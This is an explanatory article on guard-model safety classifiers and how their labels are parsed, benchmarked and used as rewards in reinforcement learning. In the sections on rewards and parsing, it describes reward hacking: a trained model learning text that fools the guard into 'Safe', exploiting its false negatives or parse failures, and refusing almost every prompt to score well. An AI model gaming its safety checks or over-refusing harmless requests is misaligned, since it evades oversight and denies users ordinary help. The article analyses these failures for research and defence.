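# Guard-model safety labels and their use as rewards in reinforcement learning

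## Guard models, safety labels and reinforcement learning

A guard model is a classifier that reads a message to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, and returns a short verdict on whether the text is safe. It is separate from the model that talks to users. Companies use guard models to filter training data and block messages in live services. Developers also increasingly use the verdicts as rewards when they train another model by reinforcement learning.

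Qwen, Alibaba's model-building team, gives a small example in its documentation for Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, a guard model with four billion parameters. A user asks how to make a bomb. The chatbot answers that it regrets being "unable to fulfill your request". The guard reads both and writes three lines:

```
Safety: Safe
Categories: None
Refusal: Yes
```

A few lines of code extract the three values. The simplest reward in the team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the guard-only reward, is 1 if the response's safety label is Safe and 0 otherwise, so this refusal gets 1. If the chatbot reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning must be Safe as well. The refusal label does not affect this reward. The report also describes a hybrid reward, which combines the safety label, the refusal label and a separate helpfulness score. The same refusal gets at most −5 under the hybrid reward.

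### What a guard model reads

Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard are language models that a developer has trained further on labelled examples. Qwen3Guard receives the text to classify, a safety policy (the written rules on which content counts as unsafe) and a description of the output it must produce. The safety label gives the severity as Safe, Unsafe or, in Qwen3Guard, Controversial, a middle grade for content that services might reasonably treat differently. The category label gives the kind of harm, and the refusal label records whether the response declined the request. Developers write different safety policies, so "Safe" means roughly that a particular guard classes the text as acceptable under a particular policy, not that the text is harmless.

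A guard can classify a prompt on its own, based on what the user seems to want, or a response together with its prompt, based on what the chatbot provided. Given only the question about the bomb, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B returns Unsafe with the category Violent, and no refusal line, since there is no response yet. When the reply is included, the safety label changes to Safe because it now describes the reply, which contains nothing harmful.

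Rewards are based mainly on response classification, because the training program has to score what the trained model (the one whose behaviour reinforcement learning is changing) wrote. Public datasets also disagree less about responses than about prompts, the Qwen team found. It guesses that some dataset builders allow borderline prompts and rely on the chatbot to answer well, while others prefer to block them.

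### Counting a guard's mistakes

When a guard is used to detect unsafe text, a false positive is a safe text that it flags, and a false negative is an unsafe text that it lets through. In an example with invented numbers, people read 1,000 responses and find 100 of them unsafe, and a guard then labels the same responses.

| | Guard: Unsafe | Guard: Safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe responses | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
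| 900 safe responses | 30 false positives | 870 true negatives |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe: 90 of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags: 90 of 100, or 90%. F1 combines them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which comes to 82% here. This kind of average stays close to the lower figure, so a guard gains little by flagging everything. One that flagged all 1,000 responses would have perfect recall, 10% precision and an F1 of 18%. Plain accuracy is more forgiving of a useless guard: one that never flagged anything would still be right 90% of the time.

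In the Qwen team's tests on XSTest, a benchmark built around harmless prompts that look dangerous, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B detected refusals with 90.7% precision and 98.9% recall. The formula gives an F1 of 94.6, which matches the team's published figure. A positive in this test is a refusal, so readers have to check what a score counts before comparing it with another.

Precision also depends on how common unsafe text is. If the invented guard still catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags one safe response in thirty, but only 10 of the 1,000 responses are unsafe, it flags 9 unsafe responses and 33 safe ones, and its precision drops to 21%. Reinforcement learning changes this mix during training, because the model writes fewer and fewer responses of the kind that the guard flags. A benchmark score from before training therefore may not hold at the end of it.

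When a guard model's label is used as a reward, a false negative rewards the trained model for an unsafe response. Over many updates, the model can also learn to say less if false positives withhold the reward from harmless responses.

### From a verdict to a changed model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and so to each whole response. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. For each prompt, the training program has the model being trained write several responses and scores each one. It then adjusts the model's weights so that higher-scoring responses become more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The guard's verdict affects the weights only through the score; it doesn't enter the model as text, and nobody supplies a correct answer to copy.

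"Better" needs a yardstick. Training programs use a quantity called the advantage, which measures how far a response's score lies above or below what one would expect for that prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the possible cases: a positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves the model alone. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate the expected score. Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues did away with it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO ("policy" is the field's name for the trained model), compares each response with the others for the same prompt:

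$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here *r* is the reward of one response, *m* is the mean reward of its group and *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Each group in *DeepSeekMath* had 64 responses. The Qwen team trained with a similar method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which computes the advantage the same way.

Take four responses to the question about the bomb and score them with the guard-only reward:

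| Response | Safety label | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line refusal | Safe | 1 | +1 |
| Declines, then offers help with whatever lies behind the question | Safe | 1 | +1 |
| Vague hints at a method | Controversial | 0 | −1 |
| Working instructions | Unsafe | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and each advantage is either +1 or −1. The reward doesn't capture the difference between the curt refusal and the thoughtful one, or between the vague hints and the working instructions, so the responses in each pair get the same advantage and the difference between them doesn't affect the update.

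Dividing by the standard deviation has a less obvious effect. If three of the four responses had been Safe, each of those would have received +0.58 and the remaining one −1.73. In general, when a fraction *p* of the group earns the reward, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{Safe}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{other}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

As unsafe responses become rarer, training pushes down harder on each one that remains, and on any harmless response the guard flags by mistake. The size of the reward cancels out when it is divided by the standard deviation. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other, and gave the defender a fixed bonus for a Safe label and an equal penalty for Unsafe or Controversial. On its own, this term produces the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Not everyone keeps the division. Lambert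 notes that it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses score alike, and the *GRPO Trainer* documentation for Hugging Face's popular training library describes a setting that turns it off.

If all four responses get the same label, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds however many of the responses were bad, so four unsafe responses are as uninformative as four safe ones. To avoid this, the Qwen team sampled eight responses to each prompt before training and threw out the prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe.

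Repeated over many updates, this procedure can carry the trained model a long way from where it started. Developers often add a penalty for drift, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and a frozen copy of the starting model:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \text{average of } \left[\log p_{\text{trained}}(y) - \log p_{\text{start}}(y)\right]$$

The average is taken over responses *y* that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the trained model favours text that the starting model would almost never produce. A weight, usually written β, sets how much the penalty counts; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. The penalty limits how far training can move the model towards whatever the guard rewards, including the guard's mistakes, but it does not measure safety or quality.

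According to Lambert, most systems that train on human preferences still used a KL penalty as of 2026, while many developers of reasoning models had dropped it as their training runs grew longer and their rewards became harder to exploit. Hugging Face leaves the penalty out by default and calls this common practice. The argument for leaving it out looks weaker when the reward is a guard's label, because a guard is a learned classifier with false negatives that training can exploit, whereas checking a mathematics answer against the known result leaves little room for error.

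### Reward hacking and over-refusal

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the stand-in reward while bypassing or degrading the real objective. The model doesn't have to intend this. If a phrase happens to make the guard output Safe, training makes that phrase more common.

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. Lambert recalls a 2023 chatbot that wouldn't explain how to "kill" a Linux process, although "kill" is the ordinary term for stopping a program. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts of this sort, and refusing any of them counts as a false refusal.

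Over-refusal can be a form of reward hacking. Refusals seldom contain anything unsafe, so a model that refuses everything scores very well on a guard-only reward. The Qwen team's experiment with that reward produced a model that refused almost every test prompt. One way to detect this is to evaluate the chat model as a classifier. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) does this, counting refusals of harmful requests toward recall and refusals of harmless ones as false positives, which lower precision.

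Counting truncated replies as refusals can inflate a model's refusal rate. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), a model refused 5 of 100 harmless prompts, and another 21 of its replies were cut off at the length limit. Counting every reply that didn't comply as a refusal would have given a rate of 26%.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Model cards, technical reports and published code are close to conclusive evidence of what a guard model outputs and how a formula turns that output into a number. They do not establish whether the labels are correct.

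Benchmarks compare a guard model's labels with human labels on a fixed set of texts. They measure accuracy on text that nobody has optimised against the guard, but reinforcement learning does optimise text against it. In tests of chat models, the result can also depend on the judge. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of chat models, two automated judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (correlation 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (0.356), where borderline responses caused the disagreement. Over-refusal rates also depended on the test used, and several models refused far more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench.

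A theoretical argument starts from stated assumptions, such as a guard mislabelling a small share of responses, and derives the behaviour that optimisation would produce. It can show that a failure is possible, or expected under certain conditions, but not how large the failure will be in a real model.

Training experiments measure the change directly by comparing the same model before and after training with a reward that the experimenters chose. A gain in safety is weaker evidence when the same guard model supplies the reward and judges the result. An independent judge, meaning a classifier or model that took no part in the reward, is less likely to share the errors that training has exploited. To measure the safety of models rewarded by Qwen3Guard, the Qwen team instead used WildGuard, another guard model, and Qwen3-235B, a large general model from the Qwen family. Qwen3-235B was not fully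 independent, because a version of it had helped to label Qwen3Guard's training data. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard as both the reward and the main safety judge, and separately compared its judgments with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Developers' reports on their released models show whether companies use guard-model labels as rewards, and at what scale. They are weaker evidence of the labels' effect, because a released model has usually gone through many stages of training with several rewards at once. Outsiders can't tell what the guard's label contributed unless the developer also trained a version without it.

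## How safety labels are formatted, produced and read by software

Guard models output different information about a response, and a training program can base rewards only on the information it receives. The table compares five guards on the bomb question, first with a refusal and then with a reply that gives working instructions. The Qwen3Guard output for the refusal comes from Qwen's model card. The other entries are made-up examples in each guard's documented format. Slashes mark line breaks.

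| Guard | Reply refuses | Reply gives instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | `safe` | `unsafe` / `S1` |
| WildGuard | `Harmful request: yes` / `Response refusal: yes` / `Harmful response: no` | `Harmful request: yes` / `Response refusal: no` / `Harmful response: yes` |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | `Safety: Safe` / `Categories: None` / `Refusal: Yes` | `Safety: Unsafe` / `Categories: Violent` / `Refusal: No` |
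| gpt-oss-safeguard, told to return JSON | `{"violation": 0, "policy_category": null}` | `{"violation": 1, "policy_category": "W1"}` |
| Shieldstral, asked whether the reply promotes violence | 0.02 | 0.97 |

### Guards with built-in categories

Llama Guard has the shortest written output. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the full prompt for Llama Guard 4, which contains the conversation, a list of fourteen harm categories numbered S1 to S14, and an instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second. The output has no refusal field, so a refusal, a useful answer and an irrelevant answer can all be labelled `safe`. A developer who wants to penalise refusals, as the Qwen team's hybrid reward does, has to add another classifier.

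WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), outputs three labels at once, according to its model card. They show whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful, so software can detect over-refusal from a single output. But WildGuard gives no category, so a developer can't penalise weapons instructions more heavily than insults, or exempt a kind of content that their service allows. PolyGuard adds category codes to the same three labels, according to the *poly guard* page in the documentation of Mozilla.ai, which maintains a library for running guards.

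When Qwen3Guard-Gen classifies a response, it does not label the prompt. Its refusal label alone can't separate an over-refusal from a sensible refusal, so a developer who needs to know must run the guard again on the prompt. It does, however, add a middle grade, Controversial, between Safe and Unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines Unsafe content as harmful in most settings, Safe content as harmless in most settings, and Controversial content as everything else. Developers can count Controversial as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The guard-only reward uses strict mode.

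Qwen3Guard has eight categories for responses: violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personally identifiable information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics and copyright violation. A ninth, jailbreak, covers attempts to override a chatbot's instructions and applies only to prompts. Some categories are very broad. "Unethical acts", for example, ranges from insults to extremism.

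Guards use different category lists, and the differences would affect a reward. One of Llama Guard's categories prohibits specialised medical, legal or financial advice, and Qwen3Guard has no equivalent. A chat model rewarded by Llama Guard could learn not to answer questions about drug doses, while an answer to the same question might earn the full reward under Qwen3Guard.

### Guards that take their rules at run time

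gpt-oss-safeguard has no fixed categories and no fixed output format. The developer writes both and sends them with each text. In OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company contrasts this with traditional classifiers, which never see the safety policy and have to infer it from labelled examples.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* has templates for several output formats. The simplest is a single character, 0 or 1. Another is a JSON object (named fields in a standard text format) that also names the violated rule, and a longer version adds a written rationale. The guard model outputs its reasoning in one channel and its verdict in another, so software can read the verdict without separating it from the reasoning. OpenAI recommends stating the exact output format near the beginning of the policy and again near the end. In its early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens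 (words or pieces of words) worked best, and supplying several policies at once lowered accuracy slightly.

In an example from UC San Diego's documentation, the policy forbids requests for credentials or secret keys, and the program blocks a request if the `violation` field equals 1. Under this policy the question about the bomb should get a 0, because it doesn't ask for credentials. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents another guard of this type, acknowledges that risks the active policy doesn't cover may still get the label "safe". If such a label were the reward, it wouldn't penalize the trained model for producing harms that the developer left out of the policy.

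Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral AI released in August 2026, answers with a single token. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes moderation as a yes-or-no question. Each request contains an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a query such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the document to judge. The software ignores the word itself and computes a score, which Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, define as

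$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

where the two *z* values are the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". The score is the share of "yes" in their combined probability. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. The default threshold is 0.5.

The meaning of a high score depends on the question. A high score indicates unsafe content for "Does this content promote violence?", safe content for "Is this image safe from violence?", and a refusal for "Does the assistant refuse to answer the user's request?" Shieldstral's training data included all three kinds of question. A developer who rewords the query could therefore invert a reward without changing the code that reads the score.

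The single token also doesn't identify the category of harm. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied Shieldstral to a moderation policy for the social network Bluesky and needed ten calls per post, one for each harm label. The program then chose the label with the highest score, or "safe" if every score was below 0.5. Each extra call adds computation and another chance of a false positive. If each call wrongly flagged 1% of harmless posts and the errors were independent, ten calls would flag nearly 10% of them.

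Developers disagree about which older guards can follow new rules. Meta invites users to edit Llama Guard's category descriptions, but OpenAI lists both Llama Guard and ShieldGemma among models with fixed policies. Calvi and colleagues classify ShieldGemma as adaptable and Llama Guard 4 as not adaptable. Anyone can edit the rules in a prompt, but the guard's training determines whether its verdicts change to match, and only a test with unfamiliar rules can show whether they do.

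### Extracting the fields

Qwen's model card includes Python code that reads the guard's output with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Two of them are:

```
Safety: (Safe|Unsafe|Controversial)
Refusal: (Yes|No)
```

For each pattern, the code takes the first match and keeps the word matched by the bracketed part of the pattern. If nothing matches, it returns `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. Both patterns are case-sensitive, so `safety: safe` doesn't match, and both require exactly one space after the colon. They don't require the line to end after the matched word, so an output of `Safety: Safe only for adults` would count as Safe.

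A third pattern collects every category name in the output. It also matches the word "None", which Qwen3Guard writes when there is no category. A safe response therefore produces a list containing "None" rather than an empty list, so a program that treated any non-empty list as a sign of harm would flag every safe response.

The model card's sample code has two errors that would confuse the prompt's results with the response's. One example stores the response's categories in one variable but prints a different one. If run straight after the prompt example, it would print the response's label, Safe, beside the prompt's category, Violent. Another example prepares the response but never sends it to the guard, then prints the prompt's result again. Both errors are easy to fix, but neither would necessarily cause a crash. A reward function with the second error would score every response on its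 prompt, so the model being trained could not affect its reward.

### When there is no verdict to read

A guard is a language model, so its output may not match any pattern the software looks for. This can happen when a length limit cuts the output short. Qwen's code allows 128 tokens, which is ample for three short lines. A guard that reasons first needs far more, and OpenAI advises against capping gpt-oss-safeguard's output.

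Live services usually block a text when they can't read the guard's verdict, which engineers call failing closed. Mozilla.ai's library does this for three of the guards in the table, according to its pages on *Qwen3Guard*, *WildGuard* and *gpt-oss-safeguard*. It rejects the text and sets a flag to record the parsing failure. NVIDIA's *output parsers* return "harmful" in the same situation. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page describes a different rule. The library rejects a text only if the guard's output contains the word "unsafe", so an empty or garbled output would let the text through.

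Failing closed, which means treating guard output that doesn't parse as Unsafe, does little harm in a live filter, where the user sees an error message and may try again. In training, it changes the model. Suppose that three of four responses are labelled Safe, and that the guard's output for the fourth, which is just as harmless, doesn't parse. A reward of 0 gives the fourth response an advantage of −1.73, the same as a harmful response labelled Unsafe would get in its place. The model learns to avoid whatever caused the parsing failure, which might be a long code listing or an unusual language.

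Failing open, which means treating unreadable guard output as Safe, is more dangerous than failing closed. If the guard labels three responses Unsafe and its output for the fourth is garbled, a reward of 1 gives the fourth an advantage of +1.73. A guard trained on a million examples of the same few lines probably fails very rarely, but rewarding those failures trains the model to produce text that breaks the guard more often.

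The training program could instead run the guard again or leave the response out of the update. Leaving it out avoids both errors but also removes any penalty for responses that cause parsing failures, so the developer would need to watch the failure rate. Either option requires a parser that reports failures separately. WildGuard's software does this, and Ecosyste.ms's copy of its documentation shows a field for parsing errors alongside the three labels.

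The reward formulas in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* don't specify how to score a response when the guard model's output can't be parsed. The guard-only reward is given only for Safe, so a response with no label should get 0. The hybrid reward gives an unsafe response at most −10, and gives the full helpfulness score to a response that is neither unsafe nor a refusal. If the code treats everything except Safe as unsafe, a response with no label gets at most −10. If the code instead checks for the labels that count as unsafe, the same response gets its full helpfulness score. A missing refusal label creates a similar problem, since code that checks for `Yes` would treat the response as not a refusal.

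### A label or a probability

A guard assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes "unsafe", and software can read those probabilities instead of the word. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page, the probability of that guard's first token serves as the "unsafe" score, and the developer sets a threshold. Moving the threshold trades false positives against false negatives without retraining.

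A probability can also separate responses that share a label. For example, four responses might have unsafe probabilities of 0.02, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, all four are labeled safe and get a reward of 1, so the model learns nothing from the group. If the reward is instead 1 minus the probability, the advantages are +1.17, +0.70, −0.49 and −1.38. The training method ThinkSafe uses a guard's probability as a reward.

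Because of the division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be exactly the same if all four probabilities were ten times smaller, running from 0.002 to 0.045. The guard would then rate every response as almost certainly safe, yet training would still push the model away from the last response and towards the first, based on differences that may be noise.

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm only if the guard is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the texts with that score break the rule. Mistral AI describes Shieldstral's score as calibrated, but the F1 scores in the technical report test only the decision at 0.5. Shieldstral's formula can also hide a failure to answer "yes" or "no", which a parser would report. If "yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "no" has 0.01, the score is 0.75, even though the guard gave 96% of the probability to other words.

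Some scores are only labels converted to numbers. Mozilla.ai's library converts Qwen3Guard's Safe, Controversial and Unsafe labels to 0, 0.5 and 1, which adds no information about how sure the guard was. In OpenAI's longest template, the guard writes `"confidence": "high"` as text rather than reporting a measurement. When a guard reasons before giving a label, the probability of that label depends on the reasoning it has just written. A label with a probability of 0.99 might have been different if the guard had reasoned through the case again.

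### How guards learn the labels and the format

In supervised training, a guard learns to reproduce the correct output for a given text, token by token, including both the answer and its format. The Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard this way on 1.19 million prompts and responses. They included pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" so that the guard wouldn't treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Chat models with safety training rarely write unsafe replies, so the team generated those with base models, which lacked that training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, with a small set of human labels as a reference.

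Few examples were naturally Controversial, so the team had to construct the grade. It divided the data into halves and trained two guards on each half, one strict and one loose, by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked an example Controversial if the two guards disagreed. The technical report contradicts itself about the proportions, stating that extra safe examples make a guard more permissive but also that the strict guard received extra safe examples. Disagreement between the guards is a reasonable proxy for content on which different services would disagree, but the team did not consult any services. Because the guard-only reward gives Controversial responses 0, the proportions the team chose also affect which borderline responses earn a reward.

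Developers can also train the guard itself by reinforcement learning. In that case the examples come with known labels, so the reward can check the guard's verdict much as it would check a mathematics answer. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, had a guard reason step by step inside a pair of tags and then put "safe" or "unsafe" in a box. The reward was

$$\rho = \alpha \times \text{format} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{accuracy}$$

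Format is 1 if the output has the required structure, and Accuracy is 1 if the output also gives the correct verdict. An output with the required structure but the wrong verdict therefore receives a reward of α, and an output without the required structure receives 0.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, multiplied the parts instead of adding them:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (\alpha_1 R_{\text{safety}} + \alpha_2 R_{\text{category}}), \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$$

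The safety and category terms are each 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The format term is 0 for any output that breaks the format, which brings the whole reward to 0. It is 0.5 if the format is correct but the whole output is at least 2.5 times as long as the reasoning. This rule is meant to stop the guard from rambling after it finishes reasoning. Li and colleagues also made the format check require a single language and penalise repetition, because guards rewarded only for correct outcomes sometimes switched languages or repeated themselves.

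With weights chosen for illustration, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Guard's output | RSafe (α = 0.2) | GSPR (α₁ = α₂ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct format, safety label and category | 1 (no category needed) | 1 |
| Correct format and safety label, wrong category | 1 (no category needed) | 0.5 |
| Correct format, wrong labels | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong format, correct labels | 0 | 0 |

On hard examples, every verdict in a group may be wrong. RSafe's reward still favours the well-formed ones, while GSPR's gives them all 0, so the guard learns nothing from that group. GSPR can probably tolerate this because Li and colleagues first trained its guard on 1,383 supervised examples, with explanations that Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote after seeing the correct labels. RSafe had no such stage, so its guard had to learn the format from the reward and the instructions in its prompt.

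GSPR's training also varied the rules. The data covered 19 sets of categories with 167 rules in total, and each prompt listed a selection that included the correct one. A guard that had memorised a single list would do badly. RSafe was trained with 18 categories, and users can supply others afterwards. In a related approach, OpenAI first trained Safety Reasoner, the internal forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding agreement with human experts' judgments.

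### Filtering, blocking and labelling

Most uses of these labels, such as cleaning training data, don't involve a reward. Calvi and colleagues had a general language model re-label public safety datasets, then removed the examples where the new label differed from the original. This removes many errors, but it also discards examples where the original label was correct and the model's was wrong, which may be the ones a new guard would have learned most from.

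Zheng and colleagues describe the usual arrangement in live services, in which a guard checks the prompt before the chatbot receives it and the reply before the user does. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, the system generates a new reply if the guard labels the first one unsafe. To save computing power, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out messages on subjects such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner examines only those. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of the company's launches.

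Qwen3Guard-Gen needs a finished text, so to interrupt a chatbot mid-reply it must reread the whole reply every few words. The Qwen team therefore built a second guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, which labels each token as the chatbot writes it. Training it required a label for every token. Human annotators often disagree about exactly where a reply becomes unsafe, so the team used Qwen3Guard-Gen to produce those labels.

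The procedure starts from replies that already have an Unsafe or Controversial label. A program cuts each reply after each token in turn, several language models write continuations from that point, and Qwen3Guard-Gen labels the completed replies. If at least 85% of them are labeled Unsafe or Controversial, the token becomes a candidate for the point where the reply turns unsafe. In pilot experiments, results from the 85% threshold agreed well with human labels.

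This test alone would often flag a reply too early. After "To build the device, you", nine out of ten continuations might be unsafe, even though those words contain nothing harmful. Qwen3-235B therefore also checks whether the text up to the cut is already unsafe on its own. The first token to meet both conditions marks the boundary. That token and all later ones take the label of the whole reply, and the earlier ones count as safe. A harmless safety tip at the end of a dangerous reply therefore still counts as unsafe.

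Mistakes by Qwen3Guard-Gen can pass to the streaming guard through these labels. The second check can correct a false alarm, but it can't catch harmful text that Qwen3Guard-Gen missed, because it only examines text that the first check flagged.

In use, the streaming guard flags a reply only after two suspect tokens in a row. The Qwen team combined it with CARE, a system that deletes the latest stretch of text after a flag and steers the chatbot towards a safer continuation, retrying up to five times. When Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, answered without reasoning first, WildGuard judged 64.7% of its replies safe without this system and 95.7% safe with it. Users had to wait for about 70 extra tokens on average. Retrying until no flag appears favours text that the guard fails to catch, but the retry limit restricts this effect. The chat model's weights stay the same, so nothing carries over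 to the next conversation.

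## Benchmark tests of the safety, category and refusal labels

Researchers test a guard by running it on labeled texts and counting how often its labels match the existing ones. They usually report an F1 score for each test set, with unsafe text as the positive class.

### Current scores

The broadest recent comparison accompanied Mistral AI's release of Shieldstral in August 2026. It covers ten guards and thirteen text benchmarks, including prompt, response and two multilingual benchmarks. The *Shieldstral* technical report gives the new guard an average of 84.9, level with gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which is nearly seven times larger. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* lists 84.0 for Qwen3Guard-8B, 83.3 for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Safety-4B, 69.1 for Llama Guard 4 and 54.7 for ShieldGemma-9B.

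These averages combine prompts and responses, but a reward depends mostly on responses. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) compared response scores on six English test sets. They measured their own guard and took the other scores from the Qwen and Mistral reports. Qwen3Guard's scores are for strict mode.

| Guard | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | Average |
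|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0-0.8B | 96.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 86.7 | 69.8 | 86.6 | 92.7 | 86.1 | 79.5 | 83.6 |
| Shieldstral | 87.0 | 62.0 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 87.2 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| WildGuard | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 83.2 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 88.2 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 93.8 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 83.3 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 | 63.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

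The top two guards are 0.06 points apart, which is too little to rank them. Lenin and colleagues chose their guard's decision thresholds on the same test sets used to score it. When they instead chose the thresholds on half of each set and scored the guard on the other half, its average was 83.3. They also designed part of the training data around mistakes on these six sets, and splitting the sets can't remove that advantage.

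Laboratories also get different results for the same guard. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 scored 81.9 on HarmBench and 69.8 on BeaverTails, while the Qwen team measured 83.3 and 68.6. Some test sets are small as well. XSTest has about 78 unsafe responses, so one more miss lowers recall by more than a percentage point.

Llama Guard 4's deficit is too large to be this kind of noise. In the *RealGuard* tests, its accuracy on responses was 76.1% but its recall was only 52.5%, so as a reward it would have treated nearly half of the unsafe responses as safe. SafeRLHF is hard for almost every guard in the table, though the averages don't show this.

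The guard-only reward also requires the trained model's written reasoning to be Safe. Reasoning tends to be long and informal, and older guards do worse on it. On a test set of reasoning traces and responses from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen3Guard-4B scored 84.0 in strict mode, compared with 71.4 for WildGuard and 59.3 for Llama Guard 4.

Accuracy varies by language too. A multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 missed 4.6% of unsafe responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi. If that guard supplied the reward, an unsafe response would be nearly five times as likely to be rewarded in Hindi as in English.

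### Wrong test labels and misleading scores

Some of a guard's apparent errors come from faults in the benchmark. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their guard and judged 66.6% to be real mistakes, 19.4% to be wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18.1% to be disagreements over policy, with some cases counted under two causes. They used their own safety policy, so another developer would divide the cases differently. Even so, a guard that made no mistakes would probably score well below 100 on these benchmarks.

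A guard can also score fairly well while barely using the response. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 averaged 72.8 on the six sets, above Llama Guard 4. Lenin and colleagues then tried it on 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but only one of them turned harmful partway through. The results were:

| What the guard flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the harmful response | 13.9% |
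| Both responses | 45.8% |
| Neither response | 40.4% |
| Only the safe response | 0% |

The guard never flagged only the safe response, which would sometimes happen if it classified responses inaccurately. It was therefore probably classifying the prompt, which both responses shared. In its training data, 97.8% of unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so training rarely required it to detect a change partway through a response.

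Such a guard would make a poor reward because it would tend to give every response to a prompt the same label, and the model being trained learns nothing from a group of responses with equal rewards. An ordinary benchmark can fail to reveal this problem because it scores each response separately.

To make the guard use the response, Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of it on 106,043 more responses, with safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt paired together. The copy learned to use the response but did worse on the benchmarks, so they averaged its weights with the original's. In an earlier round of this work, averaging raised benchmark F1 from 76.3 to 81.0 but cut recall for the point where a response becomes harmful from 72.6% to 47.6%.

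Public test sets may also have leaked into guard models' training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public prompts and 33.8% on 145 new ones. The new prompts were also subtler, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

### How the safety policy changes the right answer

Qwen3Guard-4B scores 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode on prompts from Aegis, an NVIDIA dataset. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a chatbot, it scores 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Strict mode counts Controversial as unsafe, which matches Aegis's labels more often because Aegis has stricter labelling rules. The scores can differ this much without errors in either dataset because the labelling rules differ.

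The choice of mode also affects published averages. Across seven sets of prompts, this guard averages 85.6 in strict mode and 86.2 in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists 89.3 because it takes the better mode for each set, while the *Shieldstral* comparison averages the two modes. A reward normally uses one mode throughout training, so 89.3 overstates its accuracy. The mode matters less for responses. The two scores differ by less than four points on six of the seven response sets, and by 5.3 points on the seventh, SafeRLHF.

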